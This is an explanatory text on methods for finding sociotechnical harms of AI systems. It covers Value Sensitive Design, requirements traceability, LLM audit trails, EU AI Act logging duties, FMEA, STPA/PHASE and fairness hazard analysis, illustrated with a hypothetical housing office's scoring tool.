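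The team removed the sliders, moved the cards into a popular design program and added a map on which designers set two values against each other. Twelve designers then used this version in sessions of about 90 minutes to invent an AI product for students or city residents. One had sketched a feature that would suggest breaks whenever it detected stress. After placing the autonomy card next to another card, the designer saw that the feature took a choice away from the student and restructured the whole concept.

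Designers who came across harms in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 major revisions, compared with 1.84 for the others. This is weak evidence that the cards caused the revisions, because Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues did not assign the timing at random and no group worked without the toolkit. The averages are also puzzling, because no way of splitting 12 people into two groups gives 3.26 or 1.84 if each person made a whole number of revisions. The figures may come from another kind of score. The study ended with sketches, and nobody built the products or asked students and residents about them. The team describes the toolkit as a support for early reflection that cannot replace the full method.

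### Whose values count

In principle, anybody on Earth could be an indirect stakeholder of a large system. Researchers have narrowed the definition to people whom a technology significantly affects, but somebody still has to decide who those people are. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) objects that the method leaves this choice to the researcher, and that unexamined intuitions about whom to include have caused severe harm, often to groups that were already marginalised. Friedman and colleagues' answer is to give a written reason for every inclusion and exclusion, which allows outsiders to challenge a bad choice but does not prevent one.

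Designers can also consult people and then ignore them. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), a study of a proposed wildfire risk tool for Los Angeles County, cites a warning that participation becomes symbolic when communities have no real influence over important decisions. As a remedy, it explores documenting how residents' comments lead to specific design requirements, while designers can still change the model and the interface. Without such a record, residents cannot tell whether their input affected the design.

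### Are some values universal?

Friedman and colleagues drew up a list of values that technology often affects. It now has thirteen: accountability, autonomy, calmness, courtesy, environmental sustainability, freedom from bias, human welfare, identity, informed consent, ownership and property, privacy, trust and universal usability. Critics call the list arbitrary and incomplete. They also worry that designers will apply it in places where people have other concerns or understand the same words differently.

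According to Cociancig and Heuer's *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Friedman and her co-workers were at first vaguely open to the idea that the values they list are universal, then held that some are, and now give no definitive answer. They present the list as a starting point for designers to extend.

Interviews can miss values that a list includes, because people may not mention something they have learned to live without. An applicant whom offices have refused for years without explanation may no longer expect one, but seeing "accountability" on the list could prompt the interviewer to ask about it. The list does not include dignity by name, however, so a team that worked only from the thirteen values might never ask whether the process humiliates people. Using both the list and interviews seems safest.

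A list of values does not ensure that designers consider all of them. Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies that applied Value Sensitive Design to AI. Autonomy appeared in 17 and privacy in 15, but none addressed universal usability, the value most relevant to people who cannot use an online form.

### Settling conflicts without an ethical theory

Value Sensitive Design has no ethical theory of its own, and the philosopher Manders-Huits objected that interviews can show what people value but not what designers ought to do. If most existing tenants wanted recent migrants at the bottom of the housing list, an interviewer could record that wish accurately, but the housing office would still need a reason to reject it.

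Friedman and Hendry reply that moral philosophers themselves disagree, and that leaving the theory open makes the method adaptable. A team can add its own theory, as van Wynsberghe did by applying care ethics to healthcare robots. The reply is reasonable, but a team that adds no theory still needs a way to settle conflicts between values.

The value dams and flows method can look like a neutral way to choose between design options. For example, a housing office might consult 50 people: 8 officers, 12 people without internet access and 30 past applicants. It would remove any option to which at least 10 per cent strongly object (a dam) and favour those that at least half find appealing (flows).

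| Option | Strongly object | Find it appealing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept applications only online | 12 (24%) | 30 (60%) | Removed |
| Add paper forms and help in libraries | 2 (4%) | 36 (72%) | Favoured |
| Give reasons in every refusal letter | 3 (6%) | 40 (80%) | Favoured |
| Log which files each officer opens | 6 (12%) | 34 (68%) | Removed |

The first three results seem fair. The fourth is harder to defend, because all six objectors are officers who do not want their managers to watch them, and the log would help show whether they read the files before refusing people. The log would have survived with a threshold of 15 per cent, so setting the threshold is a moral decision, even if it looks technical.

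Friedman and colleagues offer a partial solution: distinguish the values of stakeholders and designers from those the project has publicly committed to support. They describe a simulation of land use and transport whose designers leaned towards protecting the environment, although the project had promised to represent different views even-handedly. The team scheduled regular design reviews to keep that promise. The housing office could likewise declare that accountability to applicants is not negotiable, then ask officers how to keep a log without recording more about them than necessary.

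### Evidence from use, and the power to act

Among the 37 AI studies, 21 included all three kinds of investigation, but only one reported repeating any phase of the work. Cociancig and Heuer also found that most technical investigations "translated" values into design requirements without a clear procedure. A value can usually be translated in more than one way. In a housing office, autonomy could mean choosing among flats, correcting one's own file or refusing to be scored by software. Requirements traceability deals with how to make the chosen meaning testable. Little research examines how stakeholders' values change after a system launches, or whether the system still respects them.

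Designers may also lack the power to act on what they learn. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes a user experience worker at a large software company who, with a colleague, objected to helping a client involved in harming migrant families at borders. Her immediate manager was supportive, but a senior executive told her, in effect, to do her job, and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client. Wong concludes that researchers should also work on company procedures, law and policy, since better tools for individual designers would not have changed the outcome. An office that buys finished software has a similar difficulty, because its officers may discover what applicants value long after the vendor has settled the design.

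### Harms without a record, and harms without a rate

Value Sensitive Design can find harms that a database doesn't record because it starts with the people who might be affected, including those who don't appear in an office's files. It also doesn't require comparing groups. If an office refuses every applicant without giving a reason, applicants can still tell an interviewer that they were treated like a number. Losses of autonomy and dignity often come from treatment that is equally bad for everyone.

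Interviews are a poor way to find out how common a harm is. Suppose an advice service introduces the housing office to ten refused applicants, and six say they were refused a flat because of an error in their file. The office has good reason to investigate, but it cannot conclude that 60 per cent of refusals result from errors, because people with a grievance are more likely to visit an advice service. To estimate the rate, it would need to check a random sample of files. Empirical investigations can include statistics, as they did in the Wikipedia project, but somebody has to design that part separately.

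Value Sensitive Design is also weak at catching changes after launch. If the vendor updates the document reader a year later, the old interviews will not show whether scores have become less accurate. Friedman and colleagues' tools include field trials and long-term observation, which a team could use to keep checking the system. However, the method does not include an alert for problems or a fixed date for the next review, so the office would have to add both.

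### The housing office

The office's stakeholder analysis should begin with the people who need social housing, because a list taken from the database would include only those who have applied. Officers and applicants are both direct stakeholders, although applicants use only the online form and never see the ranking. People without internet access are indirect stakeholders, because they remain outside the process while the tool helps give homes to others (problem 3).

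The office needs to consult this group as well as name it. If it had recruited participants by email, it would have missed the 12 people without internet access. Nobody would have objected to online-only applications, and 30 of the remaining 38 people (79 per cent) would have found them appealing, so the office would have favoured the option that excludes those 12. To avoid this, it could recruit through libraries, home care services and letters, and interview people in person.

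Refused applicants are easier to find, since the office has their addresses, but they may fear that criticism will harm their next application. An independent interviewer could promise to keep their names from the office. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking for a judgment and then the reason for it. The interviewer might ask whether it is all right for the office to refuse somebody without an explanation, and why. The answers would probably reveal both parts of problem 5, the missing reasons and the lack of any way to correct a file. The solution may need little new software, since the office could write a better letter and give an officer the authority to reopen a case.

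The method is less dependable for the other four problems. Applicants with foreign documents see that the office refused them, but not that the tool misread a certificate (problem 1). For the other three, the method has the same limits as mapping. Women cannot see the men's offers (problem 2), officers may admit to skipping files only in confidence (problem 4), and interviews with applicants cannot establish whether the promised review took place (problem 6).

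## Requirements traceability

Interviews with refused applicants may convince an office that it should explain its refusals. Someone then has to turn that conclusion into a requirement, a statement of what the system or the office must do, and later check whether the requirement was met. Requirements traceability makes this check possible.

*An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) defines requirements traceability as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement" both forwards and backwards. It divides that life at the specification, the document that lists what a system must do. Tracing backwards from the specification leads to interviews, laws, meetings and the people who asked for the requirement, while tracing forwards leads to design, code, tests and use.

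Gotel and Finkelstein studied more than 100 practitioners over a year through focus groups, questionnaires and interviews, and reviewed over 100 tools and research products. The tools mainly supported tracing requirements forward, but most of the practitioners' problems involved tracing them back to their origins. Practitioners most often complained that they could not find or reach the person behind a requirement. Written records did not fully solve this, because practitioners often needed to talk to that person as well. Gotel and Finkelstein also identified a conflict of interest, because the people who could record a requirement's origins did the extra work while others benefited, sometimes years later.

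*A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (2024), which covers 77 articles, found that there was still much less research on tracing requirements to their origins than on tracing them to code. The gap matters in a public office because, if the councillor who promised "human review" has left, nobody may know whether the promise meant reading the whole file or glancing at the score.

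### Building and reading a matrix

The usual tool is a traceability matrix, a table with one row per requirement. NASA's traceability guidance, *SWE-052*, recommends starting it at the beginning of a project. The team gives each requirement a unique number, records its source, and fills in the columns for design, code and tests as it produces them. Reading a row from left to right shows what became of a requirement, and reading it from right to left shows why a piece of code or a test exists. One requirement may need several tests, and one test may cover several requirements. NASA advises making one team member responsible for the matrix, because keeping the links up to date takes a lot of work.

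Most of the matrix's value is in its gaps.

| Gap | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| A requirement without a source | The feature is unnecessary, or nobody recorded why it is needed |
| A requirement without a design element | Nobody has built it |
| A requirement without a test | Nobody knows whether the system meets it |
| A test without a requirement | The test is superfluous, or the tester noticed a need that the specification omits |
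| A design element without a requirement | The team added something unnecessary, or a requirement is missing |
| A requirement without an owner | Nobody has the job of noticing when the organisation stops meeting it |

NASA calls design elements without a requirement "orphans" and has the team discuss whether it needs them and, if so, add the missing requirements. A test without a requirement deserves the same discussion. If a tester at the housing tool's vendor had tried a few Arabic birth certificates out of curiosity, the matrix would have shown a test with no matching requirement, and somebody might have asked whether the tool was supposed to read them.

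A filled cell in a traceability matrix is less informative than an empty one because it shows only that a link exists. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) distinguishes how things relate, which organisations record with ticket and build numbers, from whether the evidence justified the next step. For example, a vendor could link the claim "reads documents correctly" to a test on five documents. The link would be genuine, but the test would be far too small to support the claim.

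### Safety-critical software

NASA requires six kinds of link for its three most demanding classes of software. These connect higher-level requirements to software requirements, software requirements to design, and design to code. They also connect software requirements to tests, known hazards, and any failures to meet the requirements. For Class D, a less critical class, NASA requires only the links to tests, hazards and failures.

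Linking requirements to hazards could have helped the engineers of the Mars Polar Lander. If they had listed the false touchdown signals as a hazard and looked for the matching requirement, they would have found an empty cell in the traceability matrix. The list of hazards has to come from another source, such as an STPA, which also produces safety requirements to put in the matrix.

Traceability also helps when something changes or goes wrong. An engineer who alters a requirement can follow its links to the code and tests that need revision. After an accident, investigators can trace what the system did back to the decision that allowed it. Kroll and colleagues observe that software should be easier to trace than most engineered products, since programmers' tools save every version of the code automatically. But teams record their reasons for changing a requirement haphazardly, if at all.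 Careful tracing from requirements to implementation happens only where regulation is strict, as with medical devices and flight control.

### What is harder with learned models

In conventional software, a programmer can often point to the lines of code that implement a requirement. If an office must reject unsigned forms, some part of the program checks for a signature. Training a model adjusts all its weights together, and an engineer usually cannot identify which ones are responsible for a given behaviour, such as reading foreign certificates. The traceability matrix therefore has to link the requirement to a model version, a training dataset and a set of test cases instead of to lines of code.

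Engineers who build perception systems for cars have met this difficulty. In the interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), seven of 19 participants raised traceability. They said it is hard to find out why a system misses a performance target, because it mixes models with ordinary code, and a module that works alone may behave strangely when combined with another. They wanted links to models, datasets and driving scenarios as well as to code. The sample is small and comes from one industry, but the housing tool has a similar structure. Either the document reader or the scoring model could cause a wrong score, and a link from the requirement to "the tool" would not help anyone work out which one did.

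Requirements such as "the system must be fair" cause a different problem, because no test can check them until somebody makes them measurable. The housing office's own figures show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Measurable form of "fair to women" | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications that differ only in the applicant's sex get equal scores | Met |
| Women's rate of offers is at least 0.80 of men's, over all flats | Met (1.06) |
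| Women's rate of offers is at least 0.80 of men's, for sought-after flats | Not met (0.67) |

All three could trace back to the same sentence in an equality policy. A matrix with only the first or second would show a requirement with a source and a passed test. Tracing lets a tenants' group see which meaning the office chose and object to it, but it doesn't help the office choose well.

Updates are a third difficulty. In conventional software, an engineer can use the links to find which tests to repeat after a change. Retraining can alter any of a model's behaviours, so a team should repeat every test linked to the model. Otherwise the matrix may still show a January pass for a version the vendor replaced in March. One remedy is to record the version number beside each result and treat the cell as empty when the version changes. This works only if the housing office's contract obliges the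 vendor to announce every update, including small ones.

### Kroll's case for tracing purposes

The traceability matrix began as an engineer's tool for keeping a product in line with its specification. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) treats tracing more broadly, as a way to make accountability practical. It argues that people must be able to establish how a system worked and how and why it was created. Records of what the software did should therefore connect to the goals of those who govern it and to the human decisions behind it. The paper derives software requirements from AI principles and policy documents from around the world, and finds that the available tools do not fully meet them.

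Transparency is a weaker requirement than traceability. The city could publish the housing tool's code and training data without explaining why it bought the tool, who decided how much weight officers should give the ranking, or who must act if officers stop reading files. A journalist would have thousands of pages and still not know whom to question. With traceable records, the journalist could start from one refusal and work back to the rule behind it, the person who approved that rule and the aim it was meant to serve.

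Organisations may produce the paperwork and change nothing. Kroll and colleagues borrow the phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" for documentation of this kind, and warn that large numbers of irrelevant records can be worse than none because they hide risks. They also consider it an open empirical question whether documents about datasets and models reduce harm. In their view, such documents are useful only when people work with them, for instance in design reviews and investigations. The housing office could check this by asking when somebody last changed something because of an empty cell.

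### Audit trails for language models

A matrix records what should happen, so investigators need records from operation to learn what happened in a given case. For language models, these records are often incomplete. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose keeping them in an audit trail, a chronological record of technical events and human decisions that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.

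They illustrate the need with a bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended product unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was running, with which instructions and settings, who approved the release, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations this information is spread over configuration files, engineering logs and emails.

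The proposed trail covers the choice of a model, its adaptation and testing, its release and its later monitoring. Unlike ordinary engineering logs, it records approvals and waivers (decisions to go ahead although a condition is not met), with the reasons and the names of those responsible, and it versions the written instructions given to a model, like code. Versioning the instructions is sensible because a bank could change one sentence of them and get different advice for every customer without changing the model.

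Ojewale and colleagues also released a software library that adds such a trail to common development tools, which is evidence that organisations can build one. Finding out whether trails reduce the number of customers who get bad advice would still require comparing organisations with and without them.

The second scenario is closer to the housing office case. A health system uses a language model to draft notes after medical visits, and some patients then get late follow-up on abnormal test results. The investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted a draft with hardly any edits, which they could not learn from a trail that recorded only what the model did.

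Even a thorough trail covers only the tools an organisation knows about. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), the lack of traceability came up most strongly in regulated and public-sector settings. One participant described colleagues who copied AI-generated content into their work with no record of where it came from. A housing officer who pasted a chatbot's summary of a file into a refusal letter would likewise leave no record of the summary's source.

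### Recovering lost links

Many organisations have requirements, code and tests but no links between them, and rebuilding the links by hand is slow. Since the early 2000s, researchers have adapted techniques from search engines to speed this up. The software compares the wording of each requirement with that of each design document or test and suggests links between the most similar pairs. An analyst accepts or rejects each suggestion.

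Recall and precision measure the accuracy of such software. Recall is the share of the true links that it finds, and precision is the share of its suggestions that are correct. Suppose a project has 100 true links and the software suggests 300 pairs, of which 90 are correct. Its recall is 90/100, or 0.90, and its precision is 90/300, or 0.30. The analyst has to reject 210 wrong suggestions, which is tedious but possible. The ten missing links are more troublesome because the software doesn't show them to the analyst. A stricter similarity threshold would shorten the list but probably lose more true links, so a team working on safety would usually accept low precision to get high recall.

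Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to what is related. "Applicants can contest a decision" and "letter template 7 includes the appeals address" should be linked but share no words. This kind of software cannot link a requirement to a test nobody wrote or a conversation nobody recorded.

### Logging and documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act legally requires some of this record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the relevant duties as comprehensive technical documentation and log-keeping, under Articles 11, 12 and 18. According to Ojewale and colleagues, the automatic logs in Article 12 are meant to let regulators verify that a system operated as intended. Verma and colleagues count government services such as social welfare among the high-risk uses, so an EU housing office that uses a scoring tool would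 probably come under these rules.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside regulated products. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties and simplified documentation for small and medium-sized companies and some slightly larger ones. The recitals of the same law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the heavier than expected burden on companies to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

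The recitals also explain that deployers may now process sensitive personal data, including ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This change could help an office test a fairness requirement. One example in the recitals is a scoring tool for public permits or licences that shuts some groups out of a service.

Companies still have work to do before the new dates. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, and that logging is frequently inadequate. Meeting the legal minimum may not be enough either. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) considers AI agents, which complete a task in several steps, and distinguishes levels of record-keeping by what an auditor can do with the record. The Act lets the provider choose how detailed its logs are, so they can support general monitoring but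 may not let an auditor reconstruct the steps behind one decision. Many companies' monitoring software already makes that reconstruction possible. To find out which step caused a decision, the auditor must be able to replay the sequence with one step changed and everything else, including the random choices, held fixed, which the Act does not require logs to support.

A replay can show whether misreading the birth certificate changed the outcome, which is the most important question for a refused applicant. If the office could rerun the case with the certificate read correctly and the score rose above those of people who received flats, the applicant would have a strong argument for a new decision. The applicant could not make that argument if the log held only the final score and the date.

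### The housing office

Suppose the housing office builds a matrix from its contract, its policies and interviews with refused applicants. NIST recommends gathering the same source material in MAP 1.6 of its framework.

| Requirement | Source | Owner | Carried out by | Test | Record in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1. The tool reads uploaded documents correctly | Vendor contract | Vendor | Document reader | 500 domestic documents: passed | Extracted text |
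| R2. The tool scores women and men alike | Equality policy | Vendor | Scoring model | Paired applications: passed | Yearly comparison of scores |
| R3. An officer reviews every refusal | Office policy | None | Officers' handbook | None | None |
| R4. Refused applicants get reasons and can correct their file | Interviews | Head of lettings | None | None | None |

Problem 6, the unverified promise of human review, is easy to see in R3. The office has made a commitment and told its officers about it, but no one is responsible for it and there is no test or log. Requirements traceability finds this problem with less effort than any of the earlier methods, because a clerk with the policy and a spreadsheet could do the check in an afternoon, without access to the model.

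Filling the gap would probably expose problem 4 as well. The office could have the software record when an officer opens a file and when the refusal goes out. Suppose the office issues 1,000 refusals, half of them on busy days, and the log records an opened file for only 500. Sorting the other 500 by date would show that nearly all of them fell on busy days. Opening a file is weak evidence of reviewing it, however, and officers who know about the log may open every file and read none. A supervisor could therefore pick a few refusals at random each week and ask the officer to explain them from the documents.

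R4 shows problem 5, the missing reasons and corrections, just as clearly, but only because the office interviewed refused applicants and somebody wrote down what they wanted. Without the interviews, the matrix would have three rows, none of them showing that applicants need an explanation. An office that completed R3 could then report that it had met every requirement.

The first two rows have no empty cells, although each relates to a real harm. R1 passed its test because the vendor used only domestic documents, so the table doesn't reveal problem 1. A reader might notice it by opening the test report, but not by just counting empty cells. R2 is true and its test is sound, but it covers only the scores. Problem 2 has no row because the office never made a commitment about the offers of sought-after flats.

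Problem 3 could even look like a success. If the office had written a fifth requirement, that everyone must apply through the online form, the matrix could show an owner, a working form, a passed test and a log of every application. The office would have met the requirement in full, and the requirement would shut out people without internet access. Tracing can show whether an organisation kept its commitments, but the office needs another method to discover that a commitment is missing or was a mistake.

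## Sociotechnical harm analysis

One way to find missing commitments is to work out how an organisation's people, rules and software could combine to harm someone. Safety engineers have long done this for aircraft and nuclear plants, and researchers are now adapting their methods to AI.

### Accidents that no single part explains

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, and the software, working as its designers had specified, kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

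Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure, which led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new software. Boeing also fell into what Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap. It argued to regulators that the same subsystem had performed well enough in a military tanker, the KC-46, to serve as sufficient evidence. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the 737 MAX, and nobody explained the differences to the pilots.

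A sensor failed in these crashes, but Kroll and colleagues also give Chernobyl as an example of an accident in which every part worked. The reactor's operators insisted that they had followed the safety procedures, and the investigation found no specific component failure. Engineers had made seemingly insignificant changes to the control rods and kept inadequate records, and the plant's engineering culture let them run the reactor in ways its designers had not intended.

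Because of cases like these, safety engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system. Testing one part cannot show what a pilot, an operator or a housing officer will do with its output under difficult conditions.

### Starting from parts or from losses

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which SMACTR auditors use to decide what to test, starts from the parts. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe how it works. Analysts list the functions of a component, or the steps of a process, and the ways in which each can fail. They score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how likely its cause is to occur, and for detection, and then multiply the scores:

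risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

On the usual scale, a 10 for detection means the failure is very hard to notice. A document reader that misreads certificates might score 8 × 6 × 8 = 384, and an upload page that crashes might score 4 × 5 × 1 = 20, so engineers would repair the reader first. The scores are less exact than they look. A rare failure that could kill somebody (10 × 2 × 5) and a common nuisance (4 × 5 × 5) both come to 100.

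FMEA suits harms that begin when something breaks. An analyst can also apply it to people by listing "officer reads the file" as a step and "officer skips it" as a failure. But the analyst considers failures one at a time, and so has little reason to ask whether two steps that both work could still produce a wrong refusal.

Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) first decide which losses are unacceptable, then work back to the decisions that could cause them. A loss can happen without anything breaking, because a decision can be correct under the rules and still be dangerous in a particular situation. STPA does not estimate likelihoods. Nancy Leveson, who developed the theory behind it, considers the probability of such accidents unknowable.

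### The four steps of STPA

**Losses, hazards and boundary.** A loss occurs when something that a stakeholder values is violated or disregarded. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a company that repairs a roof. The loss is a worker's life, and the hazard is that workers could fall from a steep, bare edge. The boundary encloses what the company can control, which includes fencing this roof but not the neighbour's.

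The analysts draw a control diagram, which shows who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, an organisation or an algorithm. It sends control actions down to the process it controls and receives feedback from it. Each controller has a way of making decisions and a process model, which is its picture of the situation. A human controller's process model is what that person believes about the situation.

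**Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analysts consider four ways it could lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to act, act when it should not, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or continue for too long. The analysts record each unsafe action in five parts: the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard.

**Loss scenarios and requirements.** The analysts then look for reasons a controller might take the unsafe action. The controller may have a bad decision rule or false beliefs, or its feedback may be missing or wrong. In one worked example, a judge enters incorrect information into COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. One scenario is that COMPAS returns a score without feedback on the quality of the data, so the judge never learns of the mistake. Each scenario suggests a requirement that would prevent it, such as a check on the data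 before the tool calculates a score.

### The housing office

Problem 4, in which officers accept the ranking on busy days without reading the files, suits this method well. The analysis could begin with two losses and two hazards.

- Loss 1: an applicant misses out on a home that a correct decision would have given them.
- Loss 2: an applicant cannot understand or contest a decision.
- Hazard 1: a wrong score decides an application and nobody has checked it (loss 1).
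- Hazard 2: a refusal stands although the applicant could have pointed out an error in the file (losses 1 and 2).

The boundary includes the office's managers, its officers, the tool and the applicants. It excludes the city's housing shortage and the vendor's training process, except for what the office can demand of the vendor in its contract.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
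|---|---|---|---|
| Head of lettings | Officers | Review policy, deadlines | Number of cases closed each day |
| Officer | The applicant's case | Offer or refusal | The tool's ranking, and the file if the officer opens it |

One unsafe control action in this loop has the following parts.

| Part | In this case |
|---|---|
| Controller | Housing officer |
| Type | Acts when it is unsafe to do so |
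| Control action | Refuses an application |
| Context | The tool has misread a document, and the officer has not opened the file because the office is busy |
| Hazard | Hazard 1 |

The other types produce further entries. For example, an officer may correct a file too late, after the last suitable flat has been taken, or may stop reading after the first page.

A loss scenario explains why a conscientious officer might do this. The officer has seen the tool get most cases right and believes the ranking is reliable. The screen shows each applicant's rank but not the text the tool extracted from the documents. The queue is long, and the head of lettings will see how many cases the officer closed but not how many files the officer read. The officer confirms the ranking, and an applicant whose birth certificate the tool misread is refused.

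The scenario leads to a requirement that the software must not issue a refusal until an officer has compared the original documents with the extracted text and recorded a reason. If more applications arrive than the officers can check, the rest must wait. If officers then corrected four in five errors every day, the share of decisions based on a seriously wrong score would fall from the 4.2 per cent in the mapping example to 1.4 per cent. The requirement would delay some decisions, which could matter a great deal to a family in a hostel, so the analysts should add "an applicant waits too long for a home" to the losses and look for unsafe control actions again.

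The same diagram shows two more problems, both involving missing feedback. Officers hear nothing back from refused applicants, who get no reason for the refusal and cannot correct their files (problem 5). This also helps to explain problem 4, since officers who never hear about wrong refusals have no reason to doubt the ranking. The head of lettings also receives no information about whether officers carried out the promised reviews (problem 6).

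STPA is less useful for problem 2. An analyst could describe a case in which an officer offers a sought-after flat to a man when a woman has an equal or better claim, and could notice that nobody reports offers by sex to the head of lettings. This identifies a possible disparity but not its size, because the ratio of 0.67 comes only from counting offers.

The less accurate scores for foreign documents (problem 1) appear in the loss scenario as a cause, but somebody has to test the tool to know that they occur. People without internet access (problem 3) appear only if the analysts count everyone who needs social housing as a stakeholder. If they do, the diagram will contain a group with no link to the office.

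### PHASE and its three case studies

Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft, where everybody agrees that a crash is a loss. Rismani and colleagues adapted it to AI as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). PHASE analysts use lists of sociotechnical harms and stakeholders' values to decide what counts as a loss. They draw the boundaries of the analysis around the processes of data collection, model development and model use, because developers control their data and design choices but not what the model learns.

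Two other changes concern how AI behaves in use. A tool's place in the control diagram can change. An alert that a doctor may ignore is information, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the alert controls the doctor. The housing tool's role shifts in a similar way on busy days, although no policy requires it. Analysts also consider whether retraining, updates or new uses could outpace the existing safeguards, which is less of a concern for equipment with fixed capabilities.

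Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems and developed PHASE from the experience.

| System | Role of people | Some of the losses | One unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model in the Netherlands that predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in preterm infants | A clinician makes the decision | An infant's life, patient privacy, time | The data team chooses the wrong clinical variables |
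| An algorithm in Canada that learns to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas | Nobody approves each dose | The patient's life, comfort and autonomy, money | The pump does not release enough insulin |
| Text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards | The artist writes prompts and chooses what to publish | Creativity, diversity, reputation | Developers set a safety filter that lets harmful images through |

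Each system had three boundaries and three control diagrams. For the image tools, a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague because people can use such a tool for almost anything. The boundary had to cover only making and publishing a particular output before anyone could say who was able to prevent a given hazard.

One hazard in the sepsis case is that the clinician misdiagnoses the infant, which a separate audit of the model would miss. An auditor might find the model's accuracy and fairness acceptable, but an infant could still die because a clinician trusts an imperfect alert too much, or misunderstands it and orders the wrong test. Training or a clearer alert might remedy this without changing the model.

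Another hazard is that some entries in a patient's record exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test when they are worried, and the model learns to predict sepsis from the order. It would score well on old records but give no earlier warning than the doctor's own suspicion. An auditor who only tested the model on similar records would miss this fault, but one who also examined how the hospital produced the data could find it.

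The claim about misdiagnosis is plausible, but Rismani and colleagues reasoned about what an audit would report and did not test the claim against an actual one. According to their case notes, the sepsis model was running in the background for research, so no clinician had yet used it for a diagnosis. The lead researcher carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. This is good evidence that a researcher can apply STPA to three very different kinds of AI, but weaker evidence that another team would find the same hazards.

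### Fairness Hazard Analysis

STPA follows control and feedback. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, instead go through an organisation's workflow step by step and look for places where unfairness could enter. Their method has four steps:

- A. Describe the process, including the people, software, decisions and information involved.
- B. Examine each step for ways in which it could treat somebody unfairly.
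- C. Assess the consequences of each hazard, how it could affect later decisions, and its impact and likelihood.
- D. Propose a change to the process that would prevent, detect or compensate for the unfairness.

In step C, analysts combine the two ratings in a matrix. An impact of "none" means the difference in treatment is intended and justified, such as a language requirement for an interpreter. Analysts record such cases but assign them no risk.

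| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

The choice of a single rating can change the risk level. In the housing office, where half of all applications arrive on busy days, analysts could rate the habit of skipping files as "likely" or "systemic". If they rate its impact as high, the risk is high with "likely" and critical with "systemic". Broccia and colleagues have left detailed guidance on the ratings for later work.

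The team first tried the method on a fictional recruitment process in which an AI tool ranked candidates. Three analysts found eight hazards, and the team presented the analysis to two focus groups with twelve academics in all. Participants found the steps clear and liked that the method covered people as well as software, but they considered the ratings subjective.

The team then analysed real recruitment at an industrial manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and at a university school with about 150. They interviewed human resources staff, drew the workflow and had the staff correct it. Two analysts independently marked hazards on printed copies of the diagram before agreeing on a joint list. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27 per cent of the activities and decisions in its workflow, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17 per cent. These percentages do not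 measure how many candidates suffered unfair treatment.

Only four of the 29 hazards concerned AI. Most were older problems, such as a job description written to suit a favourite candidate, or reviewers who judge applications differently as they tire. One easily overlooked AI hazard is that if the school writes interview questions with a language model, candidates who practise with the same model may find the questions familiar.

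The staff's reactions show how much outside analysts can get wrong. The analysts reported that nobody at the school was responsible for checking that recruitment followed procedure, but a manager said this was her job. The analysts had also missed a concern that the school's staff raised about informal personnel cases that never enter the official process. At the manufacturer, the director agreed that the layout of a CV could influence reviewers but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal. Neither organisation tested whether the proposed changes made recruitment fairer, and no candidates took part in the study.

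### What practitioners made of the methods

A workshop with cards is a lighter alternative to a full hazard analysis. *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, by Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, presents eleven cards for health and social care. Each card has a typical problem, such as "disrupted workflows" or "mismatched objectives", along with an example and questions. Participants rate how severe and how probable each problem is in their own project, then plan what to do about the worst ones.

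Twenty-six practitioners tried the cards at an adult social services department and a primary care network in England. A data analyst came to see that a machine learning project involved more than technology. A staff member responsible for introducing a tool was surprised to hear clinicians criticise it, because he had never before sat down with a team that used it. Two participants at the social services department later said they had discussed the planned remedies in other meetings.

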